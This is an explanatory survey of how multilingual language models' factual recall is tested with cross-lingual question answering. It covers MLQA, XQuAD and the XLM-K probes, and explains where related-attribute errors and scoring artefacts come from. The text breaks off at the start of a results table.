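# How factual recall in multilingual language models is probed with cross-lingual question answering, and where the errors come from

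## What does it mean to ask whether a language model knows a fact?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. Cross-lingual question answering tests such models by putting the same question to a model in several languages, or by training it to answer questions in English and then trying it in Hindi or Arabic. Many of the questions are about people, places and works, so the tests also probe factual recall, meaning what a model has kept from its training text and whether it can produce it when asked. Some of the wrong answers follow a recognisable pattern. For example, a model asked when somebody died may give the year of birth, and a model asked about a country may name a region inside it. In a *related-attribute error* like these, the answer is true of the entity, or of something close to it, but it answers a different question.

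Whether a language model knows a fact depends on what knowing means for such a model, and nobody has settled that. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophy paper, there is no clear definition of the kind of knowledge these models might acquire, or of the conditions for attributing it to them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) makes a useful distinction between knowledge and memorisation. A model that knows that Paris is the capital of France can use the fact in other wordings and settings, rather than only reproduce a memorised sentence. Multilingual tests are a demanding check of such knowledge because a change of language is about the largest possible change of wording.

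### Facts as triples

Researchers often write a fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object. Franklin D. Roosevelt, the American president, supplies these:

- (Franklin D. Roosevelt, year of birth, 1882)
- (Franklin D. Roosevelt, year of death, 1945)
- (Franklin D. Roosevelt, place of birth, Hyde Park)
- (Franklin D. Roosevelt, country of citizenship, United States)

An *attribute* is one relation of an entity together with its value, so Roosevelt's year of death, 1945, is one of his attributes. A related-attribute error can be very close to the right answer. Roosevelt's birth year, 1882, is also a year associated with him, and a biography is likely to put the two dates side by side. Similarly, "New York" is a related-attribute error when the question is about the country, since Hyde Park is in the state of New York.

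Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, stores such triples. *XLM-K* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it holds 85 million entities, 1,304 relations and 280 million triples. Each entry stands for an entity rather than its name, which matters because names differ between languages and can be ambiguous. *XLM-K* gives the example of Korean, where the fruit and the company Apple have the same name. To make a test question, researchers put the names from a triple into a sentence template and translate both. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) did this for 53 languages in *Multilingual LAMA*, but on average could translate only 43 per cent of the triples. A test built from language-neutral facts can therefore still have different questions in each language, so Kassner and colleagues had to compare each language with English on the triples that both shared.

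### Encoders and generative models

The models in these tests are Transformers, networks that turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, then revise that list layer by layer using the other tokens. The models differ in which other tokens they can use.

An *encoder* uses the words on both sides of a token. The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). In training, it has to predict a random 15 per cent of the tokens in a text, after most of them have been replaced with a blank symbol, some swapped for a random token and some left unchanged. Multilingual BERT was trained the same way on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with one shared vocabulary, no language markers and no mechanism for pairing words with their translations. XLM-R, which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues presented in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation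 Learning at Scale* (2019), scaled the method up to more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages.

A *generative model*, such as GPT, Llama or Gemma, learns to predict the next token using only the tokens before it. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the answer tokens before it.

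Encoders cannot write text in this way, and generative models have largely displaced them in public use, but they have not disappeared. In *mmBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) still counted the six-year-old XLM-R as the state of the art among massively multilingual encoders. They tested their own replacement on MLQA, a reading test in seven languages, where it scored 66.0 against 62.1 for XLM-R at a similar size. The older reading tests therefore remain in use, though a weakness in XLM-R does not necessarily carry over to Gemma or GPT.

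### Training in English, testing elsewhere

The general training on raw text is *pre-training*. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round that follows it, on labelled examples of one task. For question answering, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, a set of about 100,000 English questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. This is *extractive question answering*: the model answers by marking a stretch of words in the passage. Fine-tuning adds two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. If Tᵢ is the model's final vector for word i, then

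P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where the sum runs over every word j in the passage; the end works the same way with E. The model can answer only with words from the passage. In a passage that holds two years, a mistaken answer to a question about one of them is quite likely to be the other.

Labelled questions are scarce outside English, so researchers commonly fine-tune a model on English alone and test it in other languages. This is called *zero-shot transfer* because the model is trained on zero task examples in the test language. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) measured how well it works. After fine-tuning on English to pick out names in text, multilingual BERT scored 90.7 out of 100 in English, 73.6 in Spanish and 69.7 in German. On tagging parts of speech, training in Urdu gave 91 per cent accuracy in Hindi, which uses a different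 script, but training in English gave only 49 per cent in Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order explained the difference, because transfer worked best between languages that order subject, verb and object the same way.

The model's pre-training data must still include the language. On sentences that mixed Hindi and English, accuracy was 87 per cent when the Hindi words were in Devanagari and 50 per cent when they were in Latin letters. Researchers also use "zero-shot" somewhat loosely. Jiang and colleagues trained XLM-K on its tasks using only English examples, but chose which version to keep by its average score on development questions in all the test languages. Conneau and colleagues, who recommended a similar procedure, acknowledged that it is not fully zero-shot.

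### The same question, with and without a text

A tester can ask a model "In what year did Franklin D. Roosevelt die?" in two ways. In an *open-book test*, the model also receives a text that contains the answer, such as "Franklin D. Roosevelt (1882–1945), of Hyde Park, New York, was the thirty-second president of the United States." In a *closed-book test*, the model receives only the question and must answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Either test can cross languages. An open-book test, for instance, can pair a question in German with a text in English.

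The exam analogy comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. Their open-book systems could also search an outside collection for the text. For the closed-book test, they fine-tuned T5, a Google model that generates its answers, on questions with no accompanying text. On quiz questions, the score rose from 23.8 per cent with 220 million parameters (the model's weights) to 42.3 per cent with 11 billion. Encoders answer by marking words in a passage, so they cannot take this test as it stands. Testers instead rewrite the question as a sentence with a blank in it, called a cloze prompt.

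The effect of supplying a text is clearest when the same model is tested with and without it. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models with entirely public training data, on questions whose answers occur in those data. The best model correctly answered about 23 per cent of the SQuAD questions with no text, 78 per cent with the original SQuAD passage, and 59 per cent with an extract from a web page in the training data that also contained the answer. How easily a model extracts a fact from a text can therefore depend on which text it is given.

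### Where right and wrong answers come from

A language model can answer an open-book question by reading the supplied passage, without having memorised the fact. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, pre-trained models on text in which a program had replaced most names of people, places and organisations with neutral labels. Years stayed in, so a model might learn that some person died in 1945, but not that the person was Roosevelt. Closed-book accuracy fell almost to chance, but with passages supplied, the same models did better than ordinary models of the same size. The version trained on the most text scored 56.7 on SQuAD, against 49.8 for the ordinary model.

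Ordinary models probably combine memory with what they read in the passage. Gu and colleagues gave their models the SQuAD passage for every question and compared questions whose answers occur in the training data with questions whose answers do not. The best model answered 78 per cent of the first group correctly and 74 per cent of the second. They take this as a sign that memory supplements the text. They may be right, but the gap could also arise because facts that are common on the web come with simpler questions and passages.

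A model can also answer correctly by guessing, for example that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy. Kassner and colleagues report that multilingual BERT, working in English, correctly filled 35.0 per cent of a standard set of blanks, but 25.7 per cent after the easily guessed ones were removed. Guessing helps much less when there are many possible answers. Gu and colleagues tested one of their models, without giving it a text to consult, on questions whose answers they could not find in the training data. It answered only 0.8 per cent correctly in one question set and 1.5 per cent in the other, and their search may have missed some of those answers.

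Wrong answers can have several causes. Models can misread the text they are given. When Gu and colleagues added four irrelevant extracts to the one with the answer, accuracy on a set of Google search questions fell from 49 to 38 per cent. The answer can also change with the language of the question, even though the facts stay the same. When Kassner and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on the same triples about where things came from, its most common answer was Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch.

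An apparent error may come from the test itself. Given the prompt "was born in", multilingual BERT tended to answer with a year where the testers wanted a city. This looks like a related-attribute error, but the wording allows either answer. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong and found that 57 of them were due to problems with the marking or the question. Of these, 20 differed from the answer key only in phrasing, 20 were correct answers missing from the key, and 17 were answers to questions that had no definite answer without further context. For example, when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, the model named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the key had "florida".

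Failures of memory need more care, because a fact can be in the weights and still not come out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, argue that one answer is weak evidence of what a model holds, and they measure knowledge of a triple by ranking instead. For a question q, take every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer, and let the model score both:

K(q) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

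A model fully knows a fact when K is 1 for every phrasing of the question. Suppose a model ranks 1945, the year Roosevelt died, above 99 wrong years but puts 1882 first. Its K for that question is 0.99, but a test that checks only the top answer gives it no credit.

The scores can come from the probabilities of the model's output or from a small classifier that works on its internal states. Across three generative models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, measured knowledge was on average 40 per cent higher with the internal scores than with the output scores. For 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The average is a rough guide, because the questions covered only four relations, each in a single phrasing, and the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

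*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view without examining the model's internals. A model *encodes* a fact if it can complete the original Wikipedia text, cut off just before the answer, or answer a question placed at that point. It *knows* the fact only if it also answers four questions about it, in two phrasings and both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Among 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent but could not directly recall a quarter to a third. When the models could reason before answering, the share they could not recall fell to 11 or 12 per cent. So for models of that size, a wrong closed-book answer to a question from Wikipedia is poor evidence that the fact is missing. It is better evidence for small models, because the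 smallest Gemma model failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts.

### What each kind of test can tell apart

In an open-book test the answer is on the page, so a wrong answer may come from misreading, the change of language or bad marking, but not from a missing fact. Researchers can isolate the effect of language by giving the model the same question with an equivalent passage in English. They cannot tell from the score alone whether a right answer came from the page, from memory or from luck.

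A closed-book test gives the model no text to read, so a right answer comes from memory or a guess. The share of each is hard to estimate without open training data or questions that are hard to guess. A wrong answer may mean that the fact was never stored, that the model could not reach it, or that it failed to understand the question. Calderon and colleagues have models complete the original text, which helps to separate unstored facts from unreachable ones. Asking the question again in English helps to identify language problems. A model that is right in English and wrong in Hindi holds the fact in some form, though the comparison does not show whether it failed on the Hindi question or on the Hindi answer. Two of the tasks that Jiang and colleagues used to pre-train XLM-K have the model pick the right description of an entity from 32,000 candidates. A test in that form would make a lucky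 guess very unlikely, but it would no longer rule out reading, because the descriptions are themselves texts.

Asking one model the same question with and without a passage further narrows down the source of an error. If the model dates Roosevelt's death to 1882 from memory and to 1945 with the passage, the error is in recall. If it is right from memory and wrong with the passage, it has misread the passage. An answer of 1882 both times is harder to interpret, since the model may have taken the question to be about his birth. Scores alone can't reveal a faulty answer key, so someone has to go through the wrong answers one at a time, as Roberts and colleagues did with their 150.

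## What does MLQA test, and what do models get wrong on it?

MLQA is an open-book test in seven languages: English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese and Simplified Chinese. Each item has a question, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the words in that paragraph that answer the question. Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019) created it to compare languages fairly. Question-answering tests already existed in Chinese, Korean and Arabic, but different groups had made them under different rules, so a lower score in one language could mean that its questions were harder. Every MLQA question exists in English and, in most cases, three other languages.

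### How the questions were made

Lewis and colleagues looked for sentences that Wikipedia already had in several languages, because translating whole paragraphs would have been expensive and might have produced unnatural text. They found these sentences by running LASER on articles about the same topic. LASER turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists whatever their language. English and German alone gave 5.4 million matches, but only 1,340 sentences had a match in all seven languages, and most of those were opening sentences or otherwise dull. As a compromise, they used sentences shared by four languages, always including English, which left 385,396 to choose from.

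Crowd workers then read the matched English sentence in its paragraph, wrote a question and marked the shortest answer, which had to be inside that sentence. Two more workers answered each question, and Lewis and colleagues kept one of the three answers as the *gold answer*, the one that counts as correct. At least two of the three answers were identical in 88 per cent of cases.

Professional translators then translated each question and marked the answer in the other language's own Wikipedia paragraph, using the English answer as a guide. For example, a question about when the Angles migrated to Great Britain appears in English, German, Arabic and Vietnamese, each time with a different paragraph on the name of England.

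MLQA has 12,738 questions in English and between 5,029 (German) and 6,006 (Vietnamese) in each of the other languages. Of the English questions, 9,019 exist in four languages. In a sample of 500 articles, 23 per cent were about people and 19 per cent about places, so a large part of MLQA concerns the kinds of entity for which related-attribute errors are easy to make.

### Two tasks and two scores

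MLQA has no training questions. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the English SQuAD questions and then tested them in two ways:

- In *XLT* (cross-lingual transfer), the question and the text are in the same language, such as Hindi.
- In *G-XLT* (generalised cross-lingual transfer), they are in different languages, such as a Hindi question with an Arabic text. The model has to mark its answer in the Arabic.

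They chose their settings using English questions only, which makes their zero-shot results stricter than those of Jiang or Conneau and their colleagues.

*Exact match* is the share of answers that are identical to the gold answer, after a program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared tokens / tokens in the model's answer

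recall = shared tokens / tokens in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question asks for the year someone died, and the gold answer is "1926". If a model answers "May 25, 1926", one of its three tokens is right, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5, but it fails on exact match. A model that answers "1879", the person's year of birth, scores 0 on both F1 and exact match, the same as if it had marked a random word. An error about a place can score higher. If the gold answer is "Hyde Park, New York" and the model marks only "New York", its F1 is 0.67.

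The same mistake can also lower the score more in one language than in another. A model that answers "Middle Ages" when the gold answer is "Early Middle Ages" has an F1 of 0.8. In German, the period is one word, *Frühmittelalter*, so the equivalent answer, *Mittelalter*, scores 0. Lewis and colleagues adapted the scoring, for instance by splitting Chinese text without relying on spaces, but the general problem remains. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) still lists exact match among the measures that can work poorly in languages with many word endings or variable spelling.

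### The first results

The best model overall was XLM, an encoder trained on 15 languages and on pairs of translated sentences. These are its F1 scores, with the language of the text on the left and the language of the question along the top. The bold diagonal is XLT and everything else is G-XLT.

| Text | English | Spanish | German | Arabic | Hindi | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
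| English | **74.9** | 65.0 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 55.7 | 53.9 |
| Spanish | 69.5 | **68.0** | 61.7 | 54.0 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 56.5 |
| German | 70.6 | 67.7 | **62.2** | 57.4 | 49.9 | 60.1 | 57.3 |
| Arabic | 60.0 | 57.8 | 54.9 | **54.8** | 42.4 | 50.5 | 43.5 |
| Hindi | 59.6 | 56.3 | 50.5 | 44.4 | **48.8** | 48.9 | 40.2 |
| Vietnamese | 60.2 | 59.6 | 53.2 | 48.7 | 40.5 | **61.4** | 48.5 |
| Chinese | 52.9 | 55.8 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 | **61.1** |

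On the diagonal, XLM averages 59.4 across the six languages other than English. The best English-only model, BERT-large, scored 80.2 on the English questions.

The table also shows that XLM scored lower when only the question was not in English than when only the text was not. It averaged 54.6 on English texts with questions in the other six languages, and 62.1 on texts in those languages with English questions. The difference is clearest in Hindi. On Hindi paragraphs, XLM scored 59.6 with English questions and 48.8 with Hindi questions, so it could find many answers in the Hindi text that it missed when the question was in Hindi. This is probably because all its training questions were in English.

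XLM's F1 was 8.2 points lower on average when the question and text were in different languages than in XLT, where they share a language. Lewis and colleagues thought this drop small because earlier work had suggested that such models mostly look for words from the question in the text, which should fail when the languages differ. Multilingual BERT's F1 dropped more, by 10.5 points.

Multilingual BERT trained on a machine translation of SQuAD into Hindi scored 55.0 in Hindi, better than XLM's 48.8, but the same method scored only 53.9 in Spanish, where XLM scored 68.0. Later encoders did much better without machine translation. *MEGA* (2023), which compares OpenAI's models with earlier ones, lists an MLQA average of 71.6 for XLM-R and 81 for TuLRv6, a larger fine-tuned model.

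### What XLM got wrong

Lewis and colleagues went through answers from XLM that did not exactly match the gold answer, in every language, and sorted them into four groups:

- 49 per cent overlapped with the gold answer in part.
- 39 per cent were completely wrong.
- 7 per cent were acceptable answers that shared no words with the gold answer.
- 5 per cent were mistakes by the annotators.

The proportions varied little between languages. XLM's exact-match score was 49.8 in Spanish and 27.3 in Hindi, so very roughly a fifth of its Spanish answers and somewhat more than a quarter of its Hindi answers were completely wrong. Most of the rest of the gap in exact match comes from answers that were partly right, such as those that were too long or too short.

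The analysis did not count related-attribute errors separately. If a model gave a birth year instead of a death year, the answer would be counted as completely wrong, along with answers unrelated to the question. If it gave a region instead of a full place name, the answer could count as a partial overlap. The four percentages therefore don't show how common either mistake was.

Results by question type give some indirect evidence of where the errors come from. Questions that begin with "when" in the English version were easier than average for XLM in every language. "Where" questions seemed hard in Spanish, German, Chinese and Hindi, but not in Arabic or Vietnamese. Dates are probably easy because they look alike across languages and a paragraph tends to contain only a few of them. A model could still confuse two dates, doing very well on paragraphs with one year but guessing when there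 are two. Place names are harder to recognise in another script, and texts often mention a town along with its region and country.

Questions that were hard in English were not always hard in other languages. Lewis and colleagues looked at the questions where XLM's English answer shared no words with the gold answer, and found that its F1 on the same questions in other languages was lower than usual but far from zero. This is partly because the paragraphs in other languages were sometimes shorter, which makes an answer easier to find, but the researchers judged this effect too small to explain the whole difference.

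### Weak points in the data

MLQA's most obvious weakness is that each question has only one gold answer. SQuAD's development questions have several, and a model gets credit for matching any of them. When Lewis and colleagues rescored SQuAD with a single gold answer per question, XLM's F1 fell from 87.6 to 82.1 and its exact match from 80.5 to 69.7, though the model's answers were the same. MLQA scores are therefore lower than they would be with several gold answers per question, especially on exact match.

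The matched sentences are also not perfect translations. Sometimes they differ in a name or a detail, or the question makes no sense without context that the other Wikipedia lacks. Translators found no answer for 6.6 per cent of the questions in Vietnamese and 21.9 per cent in German, and Lewis and colleagues dropped those items. Subtler mismatches may have survived. The translators read only the matched sentence and its neighbours, while a model has to search the whole paragraph, whose length and arrangement can differ between languages. These differences alone could produce a gap of a few points between two languages.

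Lewis and colleagues also acknowledge that Wikipedia volunteers translated many of the "natural" paragraphs from English. This helps make the texts comparable, but it means MLQA tests reading of Hindi or Arabic text that partly comes from English.

The largest worry with newer models is that they may have seen the test during training. MLQA's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, which nearly every language model trains on, and its questions and answers have been online since 2019. *MEGA* lists MLQA among the test sets that probably leaked into GPT-4's training data, because GPT-4 could correctly describe the dataset, anyone could browse the test questions online, and MLQA was released before the model's September 2021 cut-off. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, since a model could describe MLQA after reading only the paper about it.

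The evidence of leaked test data is stronger for XQuAD, a similar test of 1,190 SQuAD questions and their paragraphs, translated by hand. Uppadhyay and colleagues collected earlier checks for such leaks, which flagged nine of ten models on XQuAD. They also cite work in which models that had seen the English version of a test got inflated scores on its translations. This could easily happen with MLQA too, because every question has an English original.

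### How generative models read across languages

Generative models write their answers, so a reading test also measures whether they keep to the exact words of the text. In *MEGA*, GPT-4 averaged an F1 of 67.2 on MLQA, against 71.6 for XLM-R. The gap was wider on exact match, at 43.3 against 53.2. XLM-R had been trained on thousands of examples to mark short answers, and GPT-4 was given four in its prompt. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) re-analysed scores from eleven *MEGA* datasets and found that GPT-4 did better overall than fine-tuned multilingual BERT, but that multilingual BERT performed more evenly across languages.

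Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, ran the G-XLT arrangement on more than 40 generative models. They used XQuAD, with an English text and an English answer, and put the question in one of the other languages. Some of their average F1 scores were:

| Model | English text, English question | English text, other question | Text and question both in the other language |
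|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, pre-trained only | 76.0 | 49.0 | 70.3 |
| The same model after Gao and colleagues' own tuning | 78.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct | 77.9 | 72.1 | 65.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B Instruct | 83.3 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, instruction-tuned | 83.7 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 78.8 | 75.7 |

The first two rows are the most informative. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained LLaMA model on multilingual instructions. Its English score hardly changed, but its score on non-English questions about English texts rose by almost 22 points. The pre-trained model must already have had most of the reading ability and language knowledge it needed, and fine-tuning taught it to combine them. Increasing model size helped less, since the 70-billion-parameter model had a larger gap between its scores on English and non-English questions than the 8-billion-parameter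 model.

In the main comparison, answers in the wrong language made up less than 5 per cent of each tuned model's errors, and gibberish, refusals and blanks together made up less than 6 per cent. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from wrong content or from copying too much or too little of the text.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether a model was using the right part of the text by altering pieces of it and measuring which piece affected the answer most. For the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model, this was the piece containing the correct answer in 94 per cent of cases with English questions and 87 per cent with non-English ones. Its F1 scores were much lower, at 78 and 72. Some of that difference comes from wordy answers, which lower F1. But a model can also rely on the right sentence and take the wrong detail from it, such as a death year instead of a birth year when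 the sentence gives both.

They describe two main phases in the LLaMA models. In the earlier layers, the model builds a representation of the question that is fairly similar across languages, with the similarity highest about a third of the way through. In the later layers, it uses that representation to find the answer in the text. In models that had only been pre-trained, the similarity between languages fell sharply in the last few layers. Further training reduced this fall, especially in the smaller model. This is a correlation, but it matches the scores in the table.

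Questions that need two texts are harder. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, used questions such as which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One text identifies her as Shirley Temple and the other describes her career. They translated the questions and texts from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and threw out every question that their models could answer with one of the texts missing, which removed most of the questions a model could answer from memory.

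The language of the text containing the answer affected F1 far more than the language of the text identifying the person. Across four models, F1 fell by an average of 0.8 points when the identifying text was in a different language from the question, and by 8.5 points when the answer text was. The second drop ranged from 2.8 points for Gemma-3 27B to 13.4 for Aya-Expanse 8B. Meng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort 2,500 of Gemma's answers, and most of the errors were false or imprecise answers, whether or not the languages were mixed.

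Gemma also sometimes answered the full question correctly when it could not answer the simpler question about who the person was. This was true of a third of its correct answers when the languages were mixed and the question was in Chinese. It still made some use of the identifying text, because its answers got worse when Meng and colleagues added other texts on similar topics. In the mixed settings, 5 to 11 per cent of its wrong answers were to questions for which it had answered both simpler questions correctly.

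Scoring against a single gold answer can easily mark a correct answer wrong. For the Shirley Temple question, the expected answer is "chief of protocol", but according to the same text she was also ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia. "Ambassador to Ghana" therefore scores 0 even though it correctly answers the question as worded.

Newer models still answer less accurately when the text is not in English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same articles in 18 languages, with questions and answers always in English. On questions that needed some inference, F1 was 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 lower on average with articles in 16 other languages, most of which have few digital resources. Every model lost between 0.062 and 0.101. The loss was largest on questions whose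 answers the text states outright, which is the kind MLQA asks. All the articles came from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, so the size of the loss may not carry over to Wikipedia. A smaller test of three of the models on other texts produced a similar ranking of languages.

### What an MLQA score says about stored facts

MLQA is an open-book test, so a good score is weak evidence that a model has stored any facts. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses MLQA but describes it as mainly a test of retrieving information across languages, which here means retrieving it from the supplied text.

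A poor score is also weak evidence that the facts are missing. XLM had trouble answering Hindi questions about Hindi paragraphs but could answer English questions about them, so its errors had little to do with its factual knowledge.

Memory can still raise the score, and it's hard to say by how much. da Silva and Eicher gave four of their models 36 of the questions without any article, and the average F1 was 0.285. Adding the English article raised it by only 0.147, and adding the article in Fon, a West African language, raised it by 0.006. The sample is tiny, and the 0.285 exaggerates what the models knew because F1 gives credit for common words in long answers. Still, the results suggest that a fair part of an open-book score can come from something other than reading the text.

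The same check would not work well on MLQA as it stands, because some questions depend on their paragraph. One asks for the names of the campuses on the eastern side of a university's land without naming the university, which is the University of California, Los Angeles. Without the paragraph, a model could not tell which university the question meant, however much it knew about UCLA.

MLQA is better suited to comparing languages because its questions come with matching paragraphs, but a gap between two languages may still reflect differences between the paragraphs, or memory that helped more in one language. The cause of an improvement from a training method can also be unclear. Jiang and colleagues report that XLM-K, which they pre-trained on entities and triples, improved on MLQA, but the improvement could come from the facts it learned or from practice in matching names and descriptions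 across languages.

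## What do the XEP and XOR probes measure?

Besides running XLM-K on MLQA, Jiang and colleagues tested its knowledge of facts more directly with two *probes*, tests meant to reveal what a model has stored, which they describe in an appendix. In *cross-lingual entity prediction* (XEP), the model is given a sentence with a name blanked out and has to pick the description of the missing entity from 32,000 candidates in many languages. In *cross-lingual object recognition* (XOR), it is given a description of a triple's subject and the relation, and has to pick the description of the object from a list of the same size. Both scores are *precision at one* (P@1), the share of questions for which the model ranks the right description first.

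XLM-K scored 2.1 per cent on XEP and 1.5 per cent on XOR. Both scores are far better than guessing, but they are hard to interpret, partly because the probes are nearly identical to the tasks XLM-K was trained on.

### How XLM-K learns from entities and triples

XLM-K is based on the smaller "base" version of XLM-R, which has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Jiang and colleagues continued its pre-training on 100 languages. They kept the task of filling in masked words, so that the model would not forget what it had learned, and added two new tasks. Both new tasks use descriptions of entities. An entity's description is the first 256 tokens of its Wikipedia page, so a well-known entity has descriptions in many languages.

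One of the new tasks is *masked entity prediction*. The questions come from Wikipedia's own links, which connect a name in a sentence to the page about that entity. Each example works like this:

1. A program takes a sentence, such as an English one that mentions apples, and replaces the linked name with a mask symbol.
2. The model processes the sentence. Its final vector at the start of the masked name is x.
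3. The same model processes a description of the entity in a different language, such as Arabic. Its final vector for a special token at the beginning of the text, c, stands for the whole description.
4. Each vector goes through a small network of its own, called a projection layer:

q = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

z₊ = W₄ ReLU(W₃c)

The W's are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A description's score is the dot product q·z, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Training pushes the right description's score above the others. Using descriptions rather than names lets the model separate entities that share a name, such as the fruit and the company in Korean. *mLUKE* (2021), by contrast, has its model predict the identity of a masked entity.

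The other new task is *object entailment*, which uses triples. One example is (Douglas Adams, educated at, St John's College). The model processes a description of Adams, perhaps in Hindi, and produces a vector s. It doesn't read the relation as words. Each relation has a code in Wikidata (P69 for "educated at"), and the model learns one vector r for each code, whatever the language. It then adds the two vectors and puts the sum through another projection layer:

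q = W₆ ReLU(W₅(s + r))

The description of the college, perhaps in English, goes through the model and a fourth projection layer, and should get the highest score. Only the relation vector r distinguishes one question about Adams from another. If r is the vector for "place of birth", the same subject vector s should lead to Cambridge, where he was born. If r had too little influence on the sum, the model would tend to choose the same object for both relations, which would be a related-attribute error.

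Both tasks use a *contrastive loss*, a number that training tries to make small:

L = −log [ exp(q·z₊) / Σₖ exp(q·zₖ) ]

The sum runs over all 32,000 candidates, including the right one. If every candidate gets the same score, the fraction is 1/32,000 and the loss is about 10.4. If the right description scores 5 points more than all the others, which are tied, the model ranks it first. The fraction is still only 0.5 per cent and the loss is 5.4, so training keeps widening the gap. The probes measure only the ranking, so they would already count this answer as fully correct. The total loss for XLM-K is the sum of the losses for the two new tasks and for ordinary masked-word prediction.

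### Where the 32,000 candidates come from

Ideally the model would compare the right description with those of all other entities, but that many descriptions would not fit in memory, so Jiang and colleagues keep a *queue* instead. It starts with random entries. After each training example, its right description joins the queue and the oldest entry drops out, so the wrong candidates for one question are the right answers to earlier ones. They tried queues of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 entries, and 32,000 gave the best results on MLQA and two other tests.

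The queue comes from image recognition. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), it lets a model compare each image with many more alternatives than it can process at once. Its drawback is that the stored vectors come from slightly older versions of the network. To deal with this, He, Fan and colleagues processed the candidates with a second copy of the network, whose weights follow the first copy's very slowly, and they got poor results when they skipped this step. XLM-K uses one set of weights for everything, and Jiang and colleagues mention no slow copy.

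The queue may also contain the right answer more than once. Jiang and colleagues describe the wrong candidates as pages about other entities, but they don't describe a step that removes a second description of the same entity. Many triples share an object. "United States" answers a huge number of citizenship questions, so the queue could easily hold both its German and Hindi pages, with one of them counted as wrong. If the probes used a list made in the same way, these duplicates would lower the scores.

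### What the probes ask

Both probes reuse this set-up. In Jiang and colleagues' XEP example, the model has to find the missing subject of "… have yellow skin". This is the masked entity task, with the same kinds of input and candidates and a list of the same size. For XOR, the model ranks object descriptions using the sum of the subject and relation vectors, exactly as in object entailment. The question about where Douglas Adams studied could be either a training example or an XOR question. The only difference is that training adjusts the weights after each answer, while the probe records whether the right description ranked first.

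Some of these questions have several correct answers. Bananas have yellow skin, but so do lemons and some apples. Adams also went to Brentwood School in Essex, so a model that chose the school over the college would be marked wrong for a true answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Prix-LM*, asked a similar question about triples and followed the usual practice of leaving other known true answers out of the ranking. Jiang and colleagues don't mention doing this.

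XOR also can't test recall of dates, because an object needs a Wikipedia page to serve as its description, and Wikidata stores a date of birth or death as a plain value with no page. The most familiar related-attribute error, giving the birth year for the death year, therefore can't occur in this probe, though confusing a region with a country can if the list includes both. Jiang and colleagues cite a triple with a date of death as an example of what their tasks teach. Object entailment seems unlikely to have taught it, but the model may have picked it up from the text of a description.

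Results labeled "XOR" in papers nearly always come from the dataset in *XOR QA* (Asai, Kasai and colleagues, 2020), where the name stands for "cross-lingual open-retrieval". The dataset has about 40,000 questions written by native speakers of Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. A system must search Wikipedia for the answer, often in English because the speaker's own Wikipedia doesn't have it. The shared name causes confusion, but the dataset doesn't involve triples and is unrelated to the XLM-K probe.

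### The scores

Scores such as 2.1 only make sense as percentages, although Jiang and colleagues print them without a percentage sign. A model choosing at random from 32,000 candidates would be right 0.003 per cent of the time. The second and fourth columns of numbers compare each score with that rate.

| Model | XEP (%) | Times chance | XOR (%) | Times chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
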